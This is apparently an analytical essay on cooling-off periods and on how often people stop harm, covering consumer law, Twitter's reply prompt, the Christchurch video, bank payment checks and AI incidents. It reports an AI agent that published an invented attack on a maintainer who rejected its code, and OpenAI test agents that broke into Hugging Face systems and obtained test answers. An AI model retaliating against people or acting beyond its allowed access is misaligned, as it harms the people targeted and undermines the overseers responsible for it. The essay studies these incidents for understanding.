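Consumer law offers a delay of similar length that has had much less effect. Under a rule that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in 1972, people who buy from a door-to-door seller can cancel within three business days and get a full refund. Lawmakers hoped customers would recover from the sales pitch once the seller had left. They also wanted to give people a chance to compare prices, which was hard to do at home before the internet.

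Consumers rarely use cooling-off periods to cancel purchases, according to evidence in *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014). The paper describes two surveys that the FTC sponsored in 1981. In one, researchers questioned more than 1,400 consumers, many of whom had bought something covered by the cooling-off rule, and none reported using the rule to cancel. In the other, executives of direct-selling companies estimated that customers cancelled 0.3% of contracts within three days. That figure may be too low, because about a third of the executives either did not know of any cancellations or left them to distributors.

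By the time Sovern ran his own survey in 2010, pure door-to-door sellers had become too rare to study. His assistants called 1,875 businesses, mainly home improvement contractors and some gyms, and 155 of those that answered said they gave customers written notice of a right to cancel. Of these, 35% said customers never cancelled within three days, and another 29% put the rate below 1%. Only 3% reported a rate of 10% or more. These figures are sellers' recollections, and firms that use high-pressure tactics were presumably less willing to talk to a researcher.

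Low cancellation rates do not prove that buyers were stuck with things they regretted. In the 1981 consumer survey, 78% were very satisfied with their purchases. About four in five also received the goods only after the three days had ended, so they had learned little about the product before they had to decide. Shop customers, who could examine the items for faults, returned almost 9% of purchases by value in 2012. Sovern warns against reading too much into this comparison, since shop returns include unwanted gifts and fraud, but it fits the idea that a delay helps more when people learn something new during it.

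Many buyers may also have forgotten their right to cancel or never noticed it. Among sellers who gave only written notice, 53% said nobody ever cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also mentioned the right aloud. One seller told Sovern's team that the firm avoided the subject because "psychologically you may induce a cancellation". Sellers chose whether to mention the right aloud, so the gap could partly reflect other differences between them.

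### Before and after commitment

Sovern suggests several reasons why people who have agreed to buy rarely back out. People tend to value a thing more once they think of it as theirs. In one experiment he cites, researchers gave some participants a mug and others a chocolate bar, and about nine in ten in each group refused to swap. A related experiment found a similar effect when people held only a coupon for a restaurant, so buyers may grow attached to a purchase before it arrives. People also tend to dismiss evidence that they chose badly. Consumer Action's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don’t work*, an Australian account of similar research, adds that people find it harder to reverse a decision after putting effort into it.

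A right to cancel may make people less careful at the start. Someone who expects to reconsider later has less reason to think carefully now, and Sovern cites research in which consumers overestimated how likely they were to cancel. An earlier study of Connecticut's one-day cooling-off period warned that dealers could use the right to cancel as part of the sales pitch.

A simpler difference is what happens if the person does nothing. A handgun buyer has to come back to collect the gun, and must then decide again before using it to hurt anyone, so the process stops if the buyer loses interest. When a customer has a right to cancel, the sale goes ahead unless they remember the deadline, contact the seller and perhaps have an awkward conversation.

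In 1968, the House of Representatives voted to make lenders disclose their terms three days before making certain loans secured on a borrower's home. House and Senate negotiators replaced this in the final text with a right to cancel for three business days after the deal. The delay was about as long, but the borrower now had to act to stop the loan. Sovern found no recorded reason for the change.

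| Delay | Time to reconsider | If the person does nothing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handgun waiting period | Typically 2–7 days | The buyer does not receive the gun | About 17% fewer gun homicides in the main estimate |
| Right to cancel a sale | 3 business days | The sale stands | 64% of sellers report that fewer than 1% of customers cancel |
| Twitter's prompt before an offensive reply | As long as the user likes | The reply stays unposted | 9% of prompted replies cancelled and about 8% made milder |

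The results in the table measure different things, so they cannot be ranked. Guns and gym memberships also differ in more than the timing of the delay. The obvious way to test whether the timing matters would be to randomly assign people to a wait before a purchase or a right to cancel after it, but nobody seems to have done this.

### A prompt before posting

Twitter ran a much cleaner experiment, although it tested a prompt more than a delay. Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021), who all worked for Twitter at the time, described it in *Reconsidering Tweets*. They enrolled 219,052 users over six weeks in early 2021, each of whom had written a reply in English that Twitter's software rated as likely to be offensive. A random half saw a prompt when they pressed the reply button. It showed them their text, asked whether they wanted to review it, and let them edit it, delete it or send it unchanged.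 The other half's replies went out immediately, without a prompt.

Users sent 69% of the prompted replies as written, cancelled 9% and revised 22%. Of 100 revisions the researchers examined, 37 were less offensive than the original, 60 were about as offensive and three were more offensive. Some users had only replaced a few letters of a swear word with asterisks. People cancelled or toned down about 17% of the prompted replies.

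Overall, users in the prompted group sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies than the control group. This is the best estimate of the prompt's effect because it comes directly from the random assignment. It is smaller than one in six largely because Twitter showed each user at most two prompts a day and many offensive replies never triggered one. People in the control group sent an average of 6.2 offensive replies each, but wrote only about 2.1 that would have qualified for a prompt.

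The prompt also seems to have affected later behaviour. About 4% fewer people in the prompted group wrote a second qualifying reply, and 13% fewer wrote a fifth. But users cancelled 11% of replies the first time they saw the prompt and a smaller share each time after that, which is a bad sign for prompts that ask people to approve an AI agent's actions many times a day.

It is hard to say how much of this came from tempers cooling. Katsaros and colleagues designed the prompt for people in a "hot state", but it imposed no minimum wait, and a user could dismiss it in a second. Users could also infer from it that their reply might cause offence, which some may not have realised. A second look is therefore the most likely explanation, along with a little new information. If the prompt had mainly saved people from hasty posts that they would soon regret, prompted users should also have deleted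 fewer tweets afterwards, but they did not.

A countdown would better test whether an impulse fades within a few seconds. In 2014, Yang Wang and others tried one that delayed people's Facebook posts, but the trial was too small to give a reliable estimate of how often people change their minds.

The Twitter experiment also leaves out everyone who typed an insult and deleted it before pressing the button. Its one-in-six figure measures only the effect of an extra prompt on people who had already decided to post. The omission matters for AI agents because people can stop by themselves while typing and rereading, and an agent takes over both steps.

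### What changes when an agent carries out the decision

Suppose a woman has compared flights for a week and tells an AI agent to book the one on Tuesday morning. Any impulse to take an expensive holiday has had time to pass, and she has already gathered most of the information she wanted, so the agent's speed takes away neither benefit. But she loses the chance to check the details again before booking. If she booked the flight herself, she would see the date, the airport and the baggage charge on the last page, and might notice that she had confused two airports.

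Suppose a tenant who is furious with his landlord tells an agent at midnight to give notice on his flat. Without an agent, he would have to find the lease, look up the notice period and write the letter. His anger might fade while he did so, and he might see in the lease that he would owe two more months' rent. The agent can read the lease and send the notice within a minute, so he has less time to calm down and no longer has to read the lease himself. He learns about the rent only if the agent mentions it before sending the notice.

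Even here, we cannot use the handgun studies to estimate how much protection he loses. They measure the effect of several days' delay, and he might have sent the letter within half an hour anyway. An agent that saves him half an hour removes only the second thoughts he would have had in that time. Any wait that the law or a contract imposes after the notice still applies.

Standing instructions are a different problem. A shop owner may think carefully before telling an agent to reorder stock whenever it runs low. Months later, customers have stopped buying one of the products, but the agent orders another hundred. A cooling-off period would not have helped, because the instruction was sensible when he gave it. When he placed each order himself, he would have remembered the unsold boxes in the storeroom. With the agent, the order changes only if he remembers to update the instruction or the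 agent notices the problem and asks.

The owner is now much like a customer with a right to cancel. Before he had the agent, nothing was bought if he forgot to place an order, but now the order goes through unless he steps in, and Sovern's evidence suggests that people seldom do. He may, however, find it easier to return goods the agent chose, since he put little effort into choosing them and has no decision of his own to defend. Whether people are quicker to cancel an agent's purchases than their own is an open question.

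## Published content and AI incidents: how often anyone stops the harm

Twitter's prompt made people look again at a reply before it went out. Once a post is online, the platform can still take it down, but this protects only people who have not yet seen it. Removal therefore prevents less harm as more people read the post.

### The Christchurch livestream

In March 2019, a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast 17 minutes of the attack on Facebook Live. *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019) gave Facebook's first account of what happened to the video. The live broadcast drew fewer than 200 views. The first user report arrived 29 minutes after the broadcast began and 12 minutes after it ended. The video had about 4,000 views when Facebook removed it.

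More than 95% of those views came after the live broadcast, so Facebook could have prevented nearly all of them by removing the video as soon as the broadcast ended. Removing it then might not have prevented the copies. Before Facebook knew about the video, a user of the anonymous message board 8chan had posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site, and after that, deleting the original could not stop the video from spreading.

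In the first 24 hours, Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies of the video at upload, about four in five of the copies it found. It removed the other 300,000 or so after they were online. The company gave no view count for those, but if they averaged only ten views each, people would have watched them 3 million times, compared with 4,000 for the original.

Facebook blocks copies of a banned video by computing a digital fingerprint of it and comparing new uploads with that fingerprint. In *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*, Rosen explained why so many copies of the attack video got through. Some people had filmed it on a television or computer screen, websites had re-cut it, and a core group kept uploading versions edited to avoid detection. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions. It began matching the soundtrack as well, to catch copies that no longer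 looked like the original.

Facebook was slow mainly because it did not notice the broadcast. Its software had been trained on too few similar videos to recognise this one, and Rosen worried that a more sensitive system would flag thousands of video-game streams and make the real emergency harder to find. Facebook reviewed reports about live videos first, but after a broadcast had ended it gave priority only to reports of suicide, so the first user's report, filed under another category, did not get priority. Facebook took the video down within minutes of hearing from the New Zealand police.

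Facebook says that nobody reported the video while it was live. Jared Holt, a reporter who had received the 8chan link, disputed this and said he had reported it during the attack, according to Business Insider. If Holt is right, at least one person was watching and willing to act, and Facebook lost his report.

Some people suggested that Facebook should delay live broadcasts, as television stations sometimes do. Rosen replied that a delay would not help because there were millions of broadcasts a day, and that it would also slow down viewers' reports and any help for the victims. A television delay works because someone at the station is watching and can cut the broadcast. Facebook could not have someone watch every stream, so a delay would mostly have shown the same video a little later.

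Court orders also come after the first viewers have seen the material. *The Law of Stop* describes two English cases in which judges banned further publication of private material. Neither order could undo the earlier disclosures, though in one case the UK Supreme Court accepted that further publication would cause fresh distress. In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 lets people ask a platform directly to remove intimate images published without their consent. The platform must act within 48 hours, whereas people uploaded 1.5 million copies of the Christchurch video in 24 hours.

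When an agent posts for its user, the platform has as much time as before to find and remove the post, but the user may never reread it. In a case from February 2026, apparently no person read the text before it went online.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the Python programming language. People download matplotlib about 130 million times a month. The maintainers accept new code only if a person who understands it is involved, so Shambaugh turned down a contribution from "MJ Rathbun", an AI agent. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers.

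Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent then looked through his past contributions, searched for personal information about him and published an attack on its blog. The 1,100-word post accused him of prejudice and insecurity, and presented invented details as fact.

Shambaugh later reconstructed the timing from the agent's public activity. The agent had started work on a Tuesday evening and published the attack about eight hours later, on 11 February. Shambaugh spent hours that day drafting a reply. The agent stayed active for 51 hours after publishing the attack, working at regular intervals day and night. It apologised in the discussion of the rejected code and in a new post, and kept submitting code to other projects.

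The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reproduces part of the statement, in which the operator denies having ordered the attack or read it before publication. The operator had told the agent to blog often so they could follow its work without getting messages, which meant any review would happen after publication. When the agent did report a comment on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

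We have only the operator's word for this, and the operator has an obvious reason to play down their part. Shambaugh believes the account, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The 59 hours of unbroken activity suggest that the agent was mostly working alone, but a person could still have asked for one post.

| Who | How they could have limited the harm | What happened |
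|---|---|---|
| The operator | Read posts before publication or shut the agent down | Told the agent not to ask, then left it running for six days |
| The developers of the AI models | Train the models to refuse such a request | One of the models wrote the post |
| GitHub, which hosted the blog | Take down the post or the account | Shambaugh asked it to keep the account online as a public record |
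| Shambaugh | Publish a reply | Drafted one the same day |

Shambaugh writes that no central actor can shut down agents like this one, because they run on private computers. The operator had also switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. But the attack was posted on GitHub, the site where the agent submitted its code, and a host can remove a page without knowing who wrote it. Removing the page might have limited the number of readers, but it would also have destroyed evidence that Shambaugh wanted to keep.

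Shambaugh's reply reached many people, and he thinks it worked "for now". Still, he estimates that about a quarter of the comments he happened to read sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked to the agent's blog instead of his account. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations he had never written. It withdrew the article and admitted that an AI tool had made up the quotations.

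*Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, an Undark opinion piece by a physician and bioethicist, proposes that every agent have a publicly named owner with the authority to interrupt it. The operator in this case already had that authority but did not use it for six days. A public name would have helped Shambaugh more, since he could only ask on his blog that people running OpenClaw agents check whether this one was theirs.

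A chatbot that only gave advice could have written the same attack, but the operator would have had to read about the rejected code, ask for a reply and paste it into the blog. Someone who took so little interest in the agent's work seems unlikely to have done this.

### Perez's count of 1,213 incidents

In *The Law of Stop*, Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, tried to find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. His evidence comes from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms maintained by a non-profit. The May 2026 version he used held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003, and he set aside 80 of them to develop the coding rules.

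Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently coded the other 1,400 incidents. For each, they recorded whether the AI system was central to the harm, what, if anything, had stopped the harm, and whether it could have been stopped. Perez dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, leaving 1,213. Written rules settled most disagreements between the models, but Perez decided those involving agentic systems or physical harm.

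The models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of the retained incidents. That sounds better than it is, because most incidents involved no stop and two careless coders would often agree by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Kappa was 0.46 for what stopped the system, which implies that chance would have produced agreement in about 63% of cases. The models agreed in only 60% of cases on whether a stop had been possible, with a kappa of 0.32. Perez points out that kappa can understate agreement when one answer dominates, but these scores are weak for judgments on which the argument depends so heavily.

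Two models can also make the same mistake. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which they had agreed, deliberately choosing hard ones, and changed five.

In 972 of the 1,213 incidents, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. Private organisations decided to stop it in 76 of the other 241, usually by withdrawing their own product. Government agencies ordered 58 stops and courts ordered 41. Platforms and cloud providers cut off the system in 34 cases. Only 32 stops came from a technical cut-off inside the system, which is what people usually mean by a kill switch.

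Perez's definition of a stop is looser than the one used for bank transfers above, because it includes halting a system after it has done serious harm. Perez counts Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, after one of its cars killed a pedestrian, and the US aviation regulator's grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX after two fatal crashes. Yet when a security robot ran into a small child in a shopping mall and the mall withdrew its robots within days, Perez coded no stop, reasoning that the harm was already complete. It is hard to see how this case differs from Uber's. In any case, people prevented the reported harm in fewer than 20% of these incidents, perhaps far fewer.

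### Stops that nobody used or nobody had

Perez judged that a stop was at least conceivable in all 972 unstopped incidents. In 340 of them, someone could have stopped the system with the means already available.

Perez's best example of an unused stop is an escalator accident in a station near Boston. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of the escalator, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. For more than 20 minutes, passengers walked past without pressing the marked stop button, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later. In terms of the earlier model, there was plenty of time and there were plenty of people, but coverage was close to zero because nobody who passed was ready to press the button.

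In the other 632 incidents, the harm could in principle have been stopped, but the means to stop it did not exist. Perez traced 506 of these to a missing legal or institutional power and 126 to missing technology. COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend, is an example of missing institutional power. Critics documented its errors and racial skew for years, but no institution had the job of suspending it. An example of missing technology is a 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white lorry that its cameras had not distinguished from the bright sky. No system yet existed that could have detected the hazard in time.

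The split between law and technology depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez counted fake images and videos that spread through platforms as legal gaps, reasoning that victims mainly lacked a remedy that works across borders. But Perez also recorded that platforms cannot reliably screen such content before it appears. Someone who gave that more weight would count many of the 506 cases as technology gaps instead. The Christchurch figures lend some support to that reading, since Facebook wanted to block every copy and still missed 300,000.

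### Why people stopped agentic systems more often

Perez found that people stopped agentic systems in 32% of incidents, compared with 23% for systems that assist a human decision and 18% for non-agentic ones. One would expect the opposite if agents leave people less time to react.

The finding also seems to conflict with the study by Wang and colleagues, in which nearly all the incidents without a timely intervention involved highly autonomous systems. But their category is about intervening before the harm takes effect, while Perez also counts many stops that came afterwards. For example, there may be no time to prevent a self-driving car from crashing, but it may still be easy to take the car off the road the next day.

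Perez's published rates and counts can be combined into a fuller breakdown:

| | Non-agentic | Assistive | Agentic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 883 | 210 | 120 |
| Stopped | 155 (18%) | 48 (23%) | 38 (32%) |
| Stop available but unused | 190 (22%) | 103 (49%) | 47 (39%) |
| No legal power to stop | 467 (53%) | 34 (16%) | 5 (4%) |
| No technical means to stop | 71 (8%) | 25 (12%) | 30 (25%) |

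Coding errors could account for some of the gap. The models agreed less often about how autonomous a system was than about what had stopped it. About 70 of the 241 stops are also contestable, and resolving the disputed cases the other way would raise the no-stop rate from 80% to about 86%. But if people had stopped agentic systems at the non-agentic rate, there would have been 21 stops instead of 38. To explain the whole gap, errors would have to account for those 17 extra stops, and random errors usually shrink a difference between groups rather than create one. Weak agreement between the models makes the size of the gap uncertain but probably didn't produce all of it.

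The mix of harms does not explain the gap either, at least as Perez tested it. Of the 120 agentic incidents, 81 involved physical harm, which people stopped less often than other harms at the same level of autonomy. The odds that someone stopped the harm were about 2.2 times as high for agentic systems as for non-agentic ones before any adjustment, and about 3.1 times as high after Perez controlled for the type of harm.

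The type of machine may matter more than the type of harm, which is what this test compares. Perez counts a system as agentic if it pursues a goal over several steps and acts on the world with limited supervision, which includes self-driving cars and patrolling robots. Among the 30 agentic incidents in which the technical means to stop were missing, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents. A self-driving car usually belongs to a known company that can recall its fleet. Unlike an OpenClaw agent, it may also need a permit that a regulator can suspend, as California did with the firm Pony.ai in 2021.

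The table supports this explanation. Among incidents in which some stop was available, people stopped 155 of 345 non-agentic systems and 38 of 85 agentic ones, or 45% in both groups. So people do not seem to have been more likely to act against agentic systems when they could. They had a way to stop agentic systems in 71% of incidents, compared with 39% for non-agentic systems, where missing legal powers were a major reason no stop was available. This calculation relies on the coders' least reliable judgment, and any stop that someone used counts as available by definition, so the exact match is partly luck.

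### Harms that never reach the database

The AI Incident Database depends on public reports, and a harm that someone prevents quietly is unlikely to make the news. An engineer who stops an agent from emailing the wrong customers, for example, has no reason to tell a journalist. The database does include near-harms but does not label them, so nobody knows how many it contains.

This selection can distort the figures a great deal. Suppose that people stop a share *s* of all harms, and that a stopped harm has a probability *a* of entering the database, while an unstopped one has a probability *b*. The share of recorded incidents with a stop is then

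*sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*)

In a hypothetical example, people stop 70% of harms, and the database includes half of the unstopped harms but only 5% of the stopped ones. Stopped harms would then make up 0.035 / (0.035 + 0.15), or 19%, of the incidents in the database. An observer would conclude that people rarely step in, even though they stop most harms.

If the chance that a stopped harm gets reported rises from 5% to 10% and everything else stays the same, the recorded share rises to 32%. That increase almost exactly matches the difference between Perez's non-agentic and agentic groups, even though people in this example intervene equally often. The groups could plausibly differ in how often stopped harms get reported. Passers-by film a driverless car that halts in the middle of a street, but a bank that drops a faulty scoring model may never mention it.

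Perez acknowledges that successful stops are less likely to be reported and that the evidence does not explain why stops become more common with autonomy. The database also leans towards recent and visible incidents, and half date from 2024 or later. The 80% therefore describes the harms that reached the public. Banks count the unauthorised fraud they block, but no one keeps a similar count of what people stop their AI agents from doing.

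### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Perez's data end two months before OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents' ability to find and exploit security flaws.

OpenAI had an early warning on 4 July, when agents overloaded one of its internal systems and caused an outage, according to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI revoked the credentials the agents had used and fixed the flaw, but this did not prevent the break-in at Hugging Face. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the break-in lasted roughly four and a half days and involved about 17,600 recorded actions.

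Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself. Its monitoring, which uses a language model to sort real alarms from noise, flagged the activity, and its staff shut the agents out and replaced the stolen credentials. The company still did not know whose agents they were when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July.

OpenAI (2026) states that its security team had also noticed unusual activity, but Hugging Face was already containing the damage when the two companies made contact. Willison writes that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the intruder had used them. That was how OpenAI discovered that the intrusion came from its own agents. Perez places this discovery four days after Hugging Face had stopped the agents. OpenAI announced the incident publicly on 21 July.

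The agents averaged nearly three recorded actions a minute, far too many for a person to check one by one. The defenders still had time because the intrusion needed thousands of steps. When a harmful task takes days, the speed of each step matters less, as long as someone notices the pattern before the task is finished.

In this case the stop came too late to prevent all the harm. The agents had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and OpenAI says they obtained solutions to the test they were taking. Hugging Face could replace the credentials, but it could not undo the agents' access to the data. Part of the intrusion took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes any day of the week, which suggests that the alert for this intrusion did not.

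## Second approvers: the Bangladesh Bank theft and Citibank's mistaken payment

A weekend also helped the thieves who took $81 million from Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, in February 2016. They had asked for $951 million. The bank keeps dollars in an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and pays from it by sending orders over SWIFT, a messaging network that links banks worldwide. The thieves used an employee's credentials, so their orders looked like the bank's own. None of the employee's colleagues saw the orders before they went out, so any second check had to come from other institutions.

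### Thirty-five payment orders

Das and Spicer of Reuters reconstructed the theft from interviews and payment messages. The first order reached New York at about 9:55 a.m. on Thursday 4 February, when it was nearly 9 p.m. in Dhaka. Another 34 arrived over the next four hours. All 35 lacked the names of the banks that would pass the money on, so the New York Fed rejected them. The thieves added the names and sent all 35 again. This time five went through automatically, one for $20 million to a foundation in Sri Lanka and four totalling $81 million to accounts in the Philippines. The Fed stopped the other 30, worth about $850 million.

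The first rejection delayed the theft, but nobody seems to have used the time to ask whether the orders were genuine. They were unusual for this account. In the eight months to January 2016, Bangladesh Bank had sent the Fed 285 orders, fewer than two per working day, and none had paid an individual. A rule that held every payment to an individual would have caught all four Philippine transfers and raised no false alarms on this account in those eight months. Such a rule is easy to pick in hindsight, and the Fed's other customers occasionally pay individuals. But card companies were already comparing payments with a customer's past behaviour as they came in, while the New York Fed usually did so the next day.

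It is still unclear why the Fed paid five orders and stopped 30. Bentley (2016), in *The New York Fed Came This Close to Stopping the $81 Million*, reports that the Fed said it had flagged the 30 for a sanctions review and only afterwards judged them potentially fraudulent. Das and Spicer found that the word "Jupiter" caused the most alarm. The Philippine accounts were at a branch on Jupiter Street in Manila, and Jupiter was also the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company under US sanctions against Iran. A person familiar with the Fed's handling of the case called it a "total fluke".

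Officials had earlier given the Fed more credit, saying in Fortune's *How a Typo Helped Stop a $1 Billion Bank Heist* (2016) that the number of orders and the private recipients had made the Fed suspicious. Both accounts may be partly true, since the Fed's first query to Dhaka, sent on Thursday evening, mentioned that the payments were to individuals. Neither account explains why five payments went through. The four Philippine payments also contained the word Jupiter, and a source close to Bangladesh Bank told Reuters that some of the blocked orders carried the same false names.

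A check meant to enforce sanctions prevented most of the loss, but the Fed did not see catching this kind of fraud as its job. Dark Reading's *Bangladesh Bank Theft* reports that the Fed's lawyer told a member of Congress that it relied on SWIFT's authentication and had no measures "designed to protect our customers from an unauthorized transfer".

The $20 million for Sri Lanka went through Deutsche Bank to Pan Asia Bank in Colombo. The thieves had misspelt "foundation" as "fundation", and Deutsche Bank asked Bangladesh Bank about it. Pan Asia probably deserves as much credit as the typo, which became the best-known detail of the case. According to a police report described in The Daily Star's *$20m she expected, but not from Dhaka*, the head of the foundation had told Pan Asia to expect $20 million from a Japanese fund and had instructed it to pass nearly all of the money on. She says she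 was deceived too. Pan Asia still refused to release the money because the amount was so unusual. One of its officials said the transfer was "too large for a country like us", as Ada Derana, a Sri Lankan news outlet, reported. The money was still there when Bangladesh Bank asked for it back. In July 2025, Bangladesh Bank held a ceremony to honour the Pan Asia staff (Ada Derana, *Bangladesh Bank honours Sri Lankan bankers for foiling 2016 cyber heist*, 2025).

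| What happened to the money | Amount | Share of the total requested |
|---|---|---|
| New York Fed did not pay | $850m | 89% |
| Sri Lankan bank held it, then returned it | $20m | 2% |
| Reached the Philippines, later returned | About $15m | 2% |
| Reached the Philippines, still missing | About $66m | 7% |

The last two figures come from an article by the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24.com (2026) on the police investigation in Dhaka. On 25 November 2026, the investigators missed their report deadline for the hundredth time.

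### Four days without a shared working day

Most of the stolen money sat in the Philippine accounts for four days. Bangladesh's weekend falls on Friday and Saturday, and the following Monday was Chinese New Year, a holiday in the Philippines. The three sets of offices were not all open on the same day until Tuesday.

| Day | Dhaka | New York | Manila |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 5 February | Weekend | Open | Open, $22.7m withdrawn |
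| Saturday 6 February | Weekend, duty staff find the orders | Weekend | Weekend |
| Sunday 7 February | Open | Weekend | Weekend |
| Monday 8 February | Open | Open | Holiday |
| Tuesday 9 February | Open | Open | Open, nearly $58m moved |

When the Fed sent its first query on Thursday evening, it was nearly 4 a.m. in Dhaka. The official on duty on Friday found that the bank's SWIFT messages had not printed. The thieves had sabotaged the system, but he assumed the printer was faulty, as it had been before, and left. Staff managed to print the messages at about 12:30 p.m. on Saturday, nearly 40 hours after the first order.

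Then they could not reach anyone in New York. They sent three emails to an address from the Fed's website that staff monitored only on weekdays, and followed up with phone calls and a fax to weekday numbers. They got a SWIFT message through on Monday, at about 1 a.m. New York time. Fed staff would have seen it when they arrived at 7:30. That was some 54 hours after staff in Dhaka had found the fraud, longer than it had taken them to notice it.

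The Fed's own questions got through no faster. On Friday, it asked Bangladesh Bank, also by SWIFT, about four payments the Fed had already made. A former employee told Das and Spicer that such clients often took up to three days to answer. No one at the Fed tried to reach the bank another way. The Fed has since set up a 24-hour hotline for the roughly 250 institutions that hold accounts with it.

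Late on Monday, Bangladesh Bank asked the Philippine bank, Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC), to freeze the accounts. RCBC's explanation, reported in The Daily Star's *How millions from the Bangladesh Bank heist disappeared*, was that the messages were wrongly formatted and not marked urgent, so they sat among other unread messages for almost all of Tuesday. By the time RCBC froze the accounts that evening, they held $68,305.

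A faster reply could have saved the $58 million only if RCBC had been willing to act on it. Under Philippine law, nobody could formally freeze the funds until someone had filed a criminal case. But a receiving bank could refuse to pay out while it made inquiries, as Pan Asia had done. Any request to hold the money would probably have come too late for the first $22.7 million, because it left RCBC on Friday afternoon, when it was the middle of the night in New York. Only a check before the Fed paid, or at RCBC itself, could have saved that part.

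### Three approvals at Citibank

Four years later, Citibank made a payment by mistake, although the bank had required three people to approve it. Citibank administered a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. On 11 August 2020, it was supposed to send the lenders about $8 million in interest, but it sent almost $900 million, most of it the bank's own money.

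Judge Jesse Furman, who heard the resulting lawsuit, explained in a 2021 ruling how this happened. Citibank was also rearranging part of the loan that day. The easiest way to do this in its software was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then redirect the principal to an internal account so that only the interest would leave the bank. Staff had to change three fields to redirect the principal, labelled "principal", "front" and "fund", but they changed only the first.

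A contractor in India entered the payment, a second contractor checked it, and a Citibank manager in Delaware gave the final approval. All three believed that changing the "principal" field was enough to send the principal to an internal account. The manager was right to check where the principal was going, and he noted in his approval that it was going to the internal account, but he relied on the same mistaken belief as the two contractors.

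The software did display a warning before the payment went out. It said that funds would leave the bank and asked whether to continue, but it did not give the amount. Since the interest was supposed to leave the bank, the warning was no surprise. Bayes' rule shows why it was useless:

odds of an error after the warning = odds before × P(warning if there is an error) / P(warning if there is none)

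The same warning would have appeared for a correct interest payment, so its probability was 1 whether or not the payment was a mistake, and seeing it did not change the odds of a mistake. If the screen had shown the total, the reviewers would have seen a sum more than 100 times what they expected.

The third approval added little because all three people misunderstood how the fields worked. A fourth approver with the same misunderstanding would have missed the error too. Checks by a relative and a teller can also fail together when a fraudster has coached the victim. Citibank's manual gave the correct instructions, so someone who had worked from it could have caught the error.

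The first contractor noticed the mistake the next morning while reviewing the previous day's transactions. Staff first suspected a software fault, and that afternoon Citibank began asking the lenders to return the money. Lenders who had received about $385 million agreed, according to the law firm Choate (2022), but others, who had received more than $500 million, refused. Furman ruled that they could keep the money, but the Second Circuit overturned that decision in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022). The ten remaining lenders had settled by December 2022, according to Insurance Journal's *Citi, Revlon Lenders Reach Deal Over $500M Accidental Payment* (2022). American Banker's *Citigroup's $900 million Revlon blunder ends with a dismissal after bank's victory* puts the amount outstanding before that settlement at $504 million.

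Citibank got its money back, but more than half of it took over two years because the lenders would not return it, even though the bank had noticed its mistake within a day. Citibank had an advantage over Bangladesh Bank because its money had gone to known investment firms that a US court could order to pay. The thieves' accounts were in false names, and most of the money that left them disappeared into casinos.

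The two cases also differ in who was checking. Citibank's reviewers had a duty to check the payment and apparently did, but they shared the same misunderstanding of the software. The institutions that saved Bangladesh Bank $870 million had much weaker duties to it, or none, but they had different information. The Fed had a sanctions list, and Pan Asia knew what a normal transfer looked like in Sri Lanka. These cases don't show that outsiders are generally better, since RCBC was also an outsider and let the money go. Famous cases are also a poor sample, because a payment that an ordinary second approver stops rarely makes the news.

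### Double checks in hospitals

Hospitals offer a better sample, since nurses give thousands of medicines a day and many wards require a second nurse to check the riskier ones. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes a classic study that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines when one nurse checked and 2.12 when two did. That is a fall of about 29%, or one error prevented for roughly every 1,160 medicines. The study's researchers doubted that such a small effect mattered clinically. If the first nurse was equally careful in both groups, the second caught fewer than three in ten of the errors the first missed. But the first nurse may have been less careful when a second would also check, because double-checking can make each person feel less responsible.

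*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports a similar 30% reduction in the risk of missed doses. But the double-checked group had only 11 missed doses among 260 prescriptions, too few for a precise estimate. The paper also summarises a systematic review by Koyama and colleagues, which found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than a single check. Most of the studies that compared the two did not define independent double-checking or did not investigate how closely nurses followed it.

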